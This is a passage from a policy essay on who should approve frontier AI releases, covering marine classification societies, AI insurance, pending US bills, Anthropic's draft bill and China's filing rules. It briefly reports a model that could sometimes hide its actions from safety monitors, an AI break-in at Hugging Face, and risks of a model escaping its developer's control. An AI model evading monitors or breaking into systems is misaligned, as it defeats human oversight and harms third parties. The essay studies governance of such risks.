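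In shipping, insurers relied on private inspection before governments did. Lloyd's Register dates from 1760, when London's marine insurers wanted reliable information about the vessels they covered. It became one of the classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships against technical rules and grant them a "class". Insurers commonly make cover depend on a ship keeping its class. Governments later required ships to meet the societies' structural rules and delegated official inspections to them. An owner whose ship loses its class can find it very hard to trade.

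The *Nicholas H* shows the limits of such a certificate. In 1986 the ship's hull cracked while it was carrying cargo across the Atlantic. A classification society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail with temporary ones after the owner resisted the expense. It sank within days, with cargo worth about $6 million. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, so it did not have to compensate them even though its surveyor had in effect consented to the voyage.

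No stock exchange, lender or insurer is yet publicly known to require an outside safety certificate before a developer releases a frontier AI model. Such an institution could impose a requirement faster than a legislature could, but it would be protecting its own money and might ask little about harm to third parties.

### What insurers cover

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI to businesses' general liability policies, using standard forms from Verisk, which drafts wording for much of the industry. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities.

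Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that pay when an AI tool makes costly errors. These products mainly suit businesses whose chatbots might give customers wrong answers. An insurer can estimate how often that happens from a chatbot's record, but it has no such record for estimating how often a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

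The developers' own insurance cover appears small compared with the harms their frameworks describe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. In the earlier hypothetical release, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of $500 billion in damage, an insurer with a $300 million limit would expect to pay only $300,000, so its premium would reflect 0.06% of the expected harm. The insurer would have a strong reason to demand safeguards against a $50 million accident, which it would pay for in full, but little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $500 billion.

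An insurer could refuse to cover a model it thought too dangerous. The developer could still release it uninsured, because neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois make insurance a condition of release.

### The five questions applied to private outsiders

Under the 2026 arrangements, no evaluator, auditor or insurer has to consent to a release. Some bills would license auditors and give their findings legal force, but none had passed by early December.

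These arrangements are strongest in the evidence they give outside evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic can question employees and use internal tools, which goes well beyond testing a finished model, and OpenAI's assessors can study models during training. But each developer granted this access and can end it.

No outsider sets the standard for acceptable risk. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wants assessors to follow, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. The assessors choose many of their own methods within those areas, but nobody has told them what result counts as a pass.

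An evaluator can refuse to endorse a model, publish a critical report or withdraw, but the developer can still release the model. Any of these actions by the evaluator might embarrass the developer into waiting, and METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions strengthens that pressure.

Neither evaluators nor insurers accept the residual risk. An evaluator answers only for its findings, and an insurer only for payments up to its policy limit. If a developer advertises a model as "independently assessed", a buyer should read the report as carefully as a government test report, and check what the developer removed and who chose the assessor.

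## Proposals for an approving authority and the arguments over them

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Under the other two, a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in.

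None of them was close to becoming law. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats then take control of both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The American proposals

| Proposal | Government consent before release? | Who examines the model or company? | Who could block a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
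|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Private verification organisations | The government, through the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | No, but models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | July version in House committees; one sponsor has since revised it |
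| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar talks | Not in the reported terms | Still in dispute in September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Registered private evaluators | A court, at the government's request | Circulated privately, leaked in October |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | In effect, yes | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

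Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a news release (Targeted News Service). In September, he had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had already made the mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the White House denies that it approves releases.

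Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline in November and the draft text on 2 December, according to a release from Beyer on Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI could also make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after signing, so the main rules would start in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027.

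FRONTIER is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have broadly stopped states from regulating AI development (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). The July bill narrowed the ban to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

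In the Senate, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. As of 14 September, no text had appeared. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes terms obtained by Reuters. The bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block some models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing, and the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

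Senator Mark Warner has proposed a safety board with 45 days' access to a model, compared with the 30 days that developers may offer under the June executive order. But access alone would not make the board an approving authority.

Proposals for prior approval predate the current bills. Congressional records include a 2024 Senate bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme would have to start within 90 days, and developers that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

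### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The July version of FRONTIER contains the most detailed proposal for a blocking power. Its strictest duties fall on developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety framework, management and safeguards are good enough. A new company that had spent $20 billion on training but had almost no revenue would not need a verifier, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

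The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This is more of a standard than California's SB 53 contains, but it could permit a great deal of risk. If a verifier simply compared expected values, a model with $100 billion in benefits could meet the standard with up to a 20% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but patients who take a dangerous drug stand to gain from it, while most victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might have gained very little.

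A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. A provisional order followed immediately by a final order would therefore last 135 days in total without renewal.

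The order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer can ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then take the case to the federal district court in Washington. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules.

The Secretary could restrict a model for only some customers, as Howard Lutnick did with Mythos 5 in June. But the bill would limit the government, because these orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick had given a different reason for blocking Fable, the fear that foreign military intelligence would use it. A future Secretary might give the same reason to avoid the bill's time limits and hearings.

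### Anthropic's draft and the courts

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic, which lost two models to a government order in June, supports a law that would let the government block models, but it wants that power to be narrow.

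The draft sets its threshold at a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The Next Web reported that the government could block the model only by proving the risk to a court, and that the evaluators would need no licence.

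Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. He has a point about speed. Lutnick blocked Fable within a day on his own signature, but under Anthropic's draft he would have had to persuade a judge first. A judge can issue a temporary order in hours when the evidence is clear, but in June the evidence was one disputed report, and the government would probably have lost. Whether that counts for or against the draft depends on whether Fable should have come off the market.

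Both sides accept a test of "imminent" danger, which is harder to apply to unlikely or delayed harms. A government can show that a model is helping someone make a weapon this week, but it would struggle to show that a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster over the next two years poses an imminent risk. A careful official would still want to examine that kind of risk before release.

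### China's filing rules

China already requires something close to prior approval, though for different dangers. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures call this filing, not licensing, but in practice a company submits its results to the provincial office, waits for the national regulator to respond and launches once it has a filing number. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

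A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, lists the 31 risks that companies test for, in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of other people's rights. The company, or a third party it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. The first threshold allows a failure rate of 1 in 20, the same rate xAI set for itself. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also put questions to the models.

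The Chinese filing process hardly addresses catastrophic risk. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The measures also do not cover research and services that the public in mainland China cannot use. A developer could therefore publish model weights for people abroad without the filing that a public chatbot in Shanghai needs.

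In China, the regulator must consent before a chatbot launches, officials see evidence, the state sets the standard, and a service without a filing can be shut down. However, the measures make the provider responsible for what its service produces. China therefore has an outside authority that approves a chatbot's content, but no official accepts the risk that the underlying model will help somebody build a weapon.

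### Would any American bill create an acceptor?

Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons, to stop a model, but need not write anything to leave it on the market. The SAFE AI Act also gives the Secretary the power to block releases, with much better evidence, because government staff would have the right to work inside the company without an invitation. The government would also set the safety standard. SAFE comes close to outside approval on four of the five questions, but a release that nobody blocked could still go ahead without any official approving it.

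The July FRONTIER text requires one signature from outside the developer. After an assessment, the company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion, signed by its lead partner, on whether those fixes are adequate to achieve acceptable risk. Of all the bills' provisions, this is the closest to a military official's signed acceptance of a weapon's risk, because a named person judges whether the remaining danger is tolerable.

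It also falls short because the opinion covers the company's practices in general, a release does not have to wait for it, and the developer hires the verifier. If a catastrophe follows, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This limit on liability matters less, since officials who accept a risk aren't normally liable for damages either. But officials answer to a minister or a legislature, while a verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

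MONITOR is the most likely source of an acceptor, because someone in government would have to approve a release. Whether that official was an acceptor would depend largely on what the approval had to contain. An official who certifies only that a developer completed every required step is confirming compliance, as a notified body does under the EU AI Act. To be an acceptor, the official must also record which dangers remain and why the public should bear them.

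Blocking models through a court, as Anthropic proposes, would not create an approving authority. A judge who refused to block a model would be ruling that the government had failed to prove its case, without deciding whether the model was safe enough to sell.

### Is liability enough?

The case for an outside approver starts from the mismatch between who gains from a release and who is harmed by it. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

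An economist might propose fixing such a mismatch by making the developer pay for the harm. The SAFE AI Act would do some of this by holding developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposed regime of compulsory testing, also treats liability as the last-resort means of enforcing the other duties.

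But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer can pay. That supports liability for ordinary accidents and an approver for the few models that could do far worse, but not a licence for every new version of a chatbot.

Accountability is a separate argument for an approving authority, and it would hold even if developers judged risk perfectly. People who will bear a danger they did not choose have a reasonable claim to know who decided on their behalf and to be able to remove that person, but voters can't dismiss a company's chief executive.

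### Racing and OpenAI's proposed limits

Much of the evidence that competition makes it harder to be cautious comes from AI developers. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise, citing competition. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Whitesides is co-sponsoring a bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

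A common approver could help because a company that waits for a safeguard wouldn't lose customers to rivals that had to wait too. This works among companies that answer to the same government. It works less well if the approver examines one company's model closely and lets another's through, as critics say happened in June.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different way to slow a race. The Next Web reported that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would move up over time. Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 every time, its perplexity is 10. A better predictor might give it 1 in 5, for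 a perplexity of 5. (More exactly, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities.)

Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can compute perplexity, so it is far easier to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem.

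The harder part of OpenAI's proposal is that somebody has to judge whether the safeguards at each limit are "adequate". If developers judge their own safeguards, the arrangement differs little from their existing safety frameworks. If they judge one another's, each has a commercial reason to find fault with a rival. If a government judged them, it would be an approving authority, making a few very large decisions instead of one for each release.

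### Nobody can yet show that a model is safe

The most serious technical objection to licensing is that no test establishes that a general-purpose model is safe. An approver would have to rely on evidence like the GPT-6 Astra results, which showed that the model could sometimes hide what it was doing from the monitors. FRONTIER asks verifiers to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against a model's benefits, but nobody has a good way to estimate that probability.

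One answer is that drug regulators never prove a drug safe either, and can refuse one because the evidence is too thin. Even if nobody can measure a model's risk, someone still decides whether to release it, and at present that is the developer, who has the most to gain. This reply has some merit, but drug regulators have trials that usually distinguish a bad drug from a good one. Without a comparable test for models, two honest officials could reach opposite decisions about the same model, and the developer could not know in advance what would satisfy them.

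An approver could begin with questions that have checkable answers: whether testers examined the version the company will release, whether the weights are protected against theft, and whether the company can switch the model off everywhere it runs. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. Everyone could understand why a developer failed one of these checks. But a developer could pass them all and still have a dangerous model, so the approval should say that it covers only these checks.

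### Who would do the work?

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill does little to establish the new Commerce office that is supposed to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in the testing regime it examined. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block one, and if it missed the deadline the developer could go ahead. CAISI's staff of about 30 would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be.

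If five developers each released a model every two months, an approver would receive 30 applications a year. With 45 days to review each one, it would have about 3.7 open at any time (30 × 45/365). Dividing CAISI's entire staff among them would put eight people on each model. METR placed six researchers at Anthropic alone, and they don't have to write decisions that will survive an appeal. The job is therefore too big for CAISI at its current size, but an agency of a few hundred people, which is small for a federal regulator, could probably do it. Paying enough to attract those people may be harder than creating the positions.

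The Foundation for American Innovation prefers FRONTIER's proposal to license private verifiers, because they have more expertise and capacity than the government and can change their methods without a new law. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. The case for government assessors seems stronger while there are so few developers, because private verifiers competing for their business would each depend heavily on keeping a customer.

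Whoever reviews the models, the law has to say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Understaffing would weaken the public's protection if developers could then release their models, and would block releases without a vote to ban them if developers had to keep waiting. US drug law lets clinical trials begin unless the regulator objects in time, but requires approval before a drug is sold. Frontier models could follow the same pattern, with early access for selected partners going ahead unless the government objects, and general release or publication of the weights waiting for a decision.

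### Political use and capture

The June order against Fable is the best evidence of what officials can do with a loosely written power. They published no standard, applied the order to one company and lifted it after private negotiations. A licensing law would let an administration do this to every developer, and more quietly, since an official who wanted to punish a company would only have to delay its application.

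But even without a licensing law, releases may still need government approval in practice. The Center for American Progress describes the handling of GPT-5.6 as formalising a practice of government approval for public releases, whatever the White House calls it. Compared with that practice, FRONTIER's written findings, expiry dates and hearings would restrain officials. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another analysis of the July text, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. The restraint on officials is weakened because the Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, would appoint the under secretary who oversees the verifiers. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an order but wouldn't need the under secretary's agreement.

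Rules for a full licence could also set a deadline, require written reasons for refusal and allow an appeal. These protections would not stop a determined administration, but each would give a court or a committee something to examine.

The opposite danger is capture, in which the approver comes to serve the companies. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would still want to be hired again, and the factory audits in Gujarat suggest that this is enough to bias them. FRONTIER is stricter. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have had acceptable safeguards. But catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could approve 100 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and still have about a 90% chance of never being found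 out (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

### Delay, foreign rivals and open weights

Delaying a release costs money. Take the earlier example of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, whose expected loss is $500 million. If a review delays the release long enough to cost the company $200 million and its customers another $200 million, it is worth having only if it removes more than 80% of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $5 million, and the same delay would cost far more than any review could save. This is a reason to review few models, and to review them quickly, and it applies more strongly to SAFE and MONITOR than to a bill that acts only in emergencies.

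Supporters of regulation dispute that safety rules slow an industry down in the long run. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in support of the kill switch bill that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may well trust a controllable product with more important work, but the delay hurts a developer before that trust helps it.

Foreign models are a bigger problem, because no American regulator can stop a laboratory in Beijing from posting its weights online. When the government blocked Fable, China's Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce the demonstration that had caused the alarm. Holding back an American model for two months would achieve little if attackers could download an equivalent.

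The objection is strong for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model and will use whichever is available, but it is much weaker for accidents. If an American model might break into other people's systems during ordinary work, keeping it off the market prevents those break-ins, whatever Kimi can do. A sensible approver would therefore consider rival models only when judging the risk of misuse. Another difficulty is that SAFE's limits on the pace of development would bind American developers but leave foreign ones free to catch up. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort.

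Open weights, however, strengthen the case for requiring approval before release. A FRONTIER order would extend to modified versions of a blocked model, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

### False assurance

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because he thought it would make people feel safer than they were. Federal approval would increase that danger. A hospital manager who hears that the government has approved a model may stop asking whether it suits the hospital, and an executive at the developer may stop worrying about a hazard once an official has accepted it. A Chinese filing number already has this problem in a small way, since it shows that a chatbot met a standard for its answers but not whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

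The danger is real, but people form the same impression from phrases such as "tested by the government", even when no one has made a decision. An authority can at least state the limits of its approval. It could specify the version and how the developer may release it, list the dangers that testers did and did not look for, and make the approval expire when the model changes. It could also describe the remaining risk in a sentence that a hospital manager could understand, and name the official who accepted that risk.
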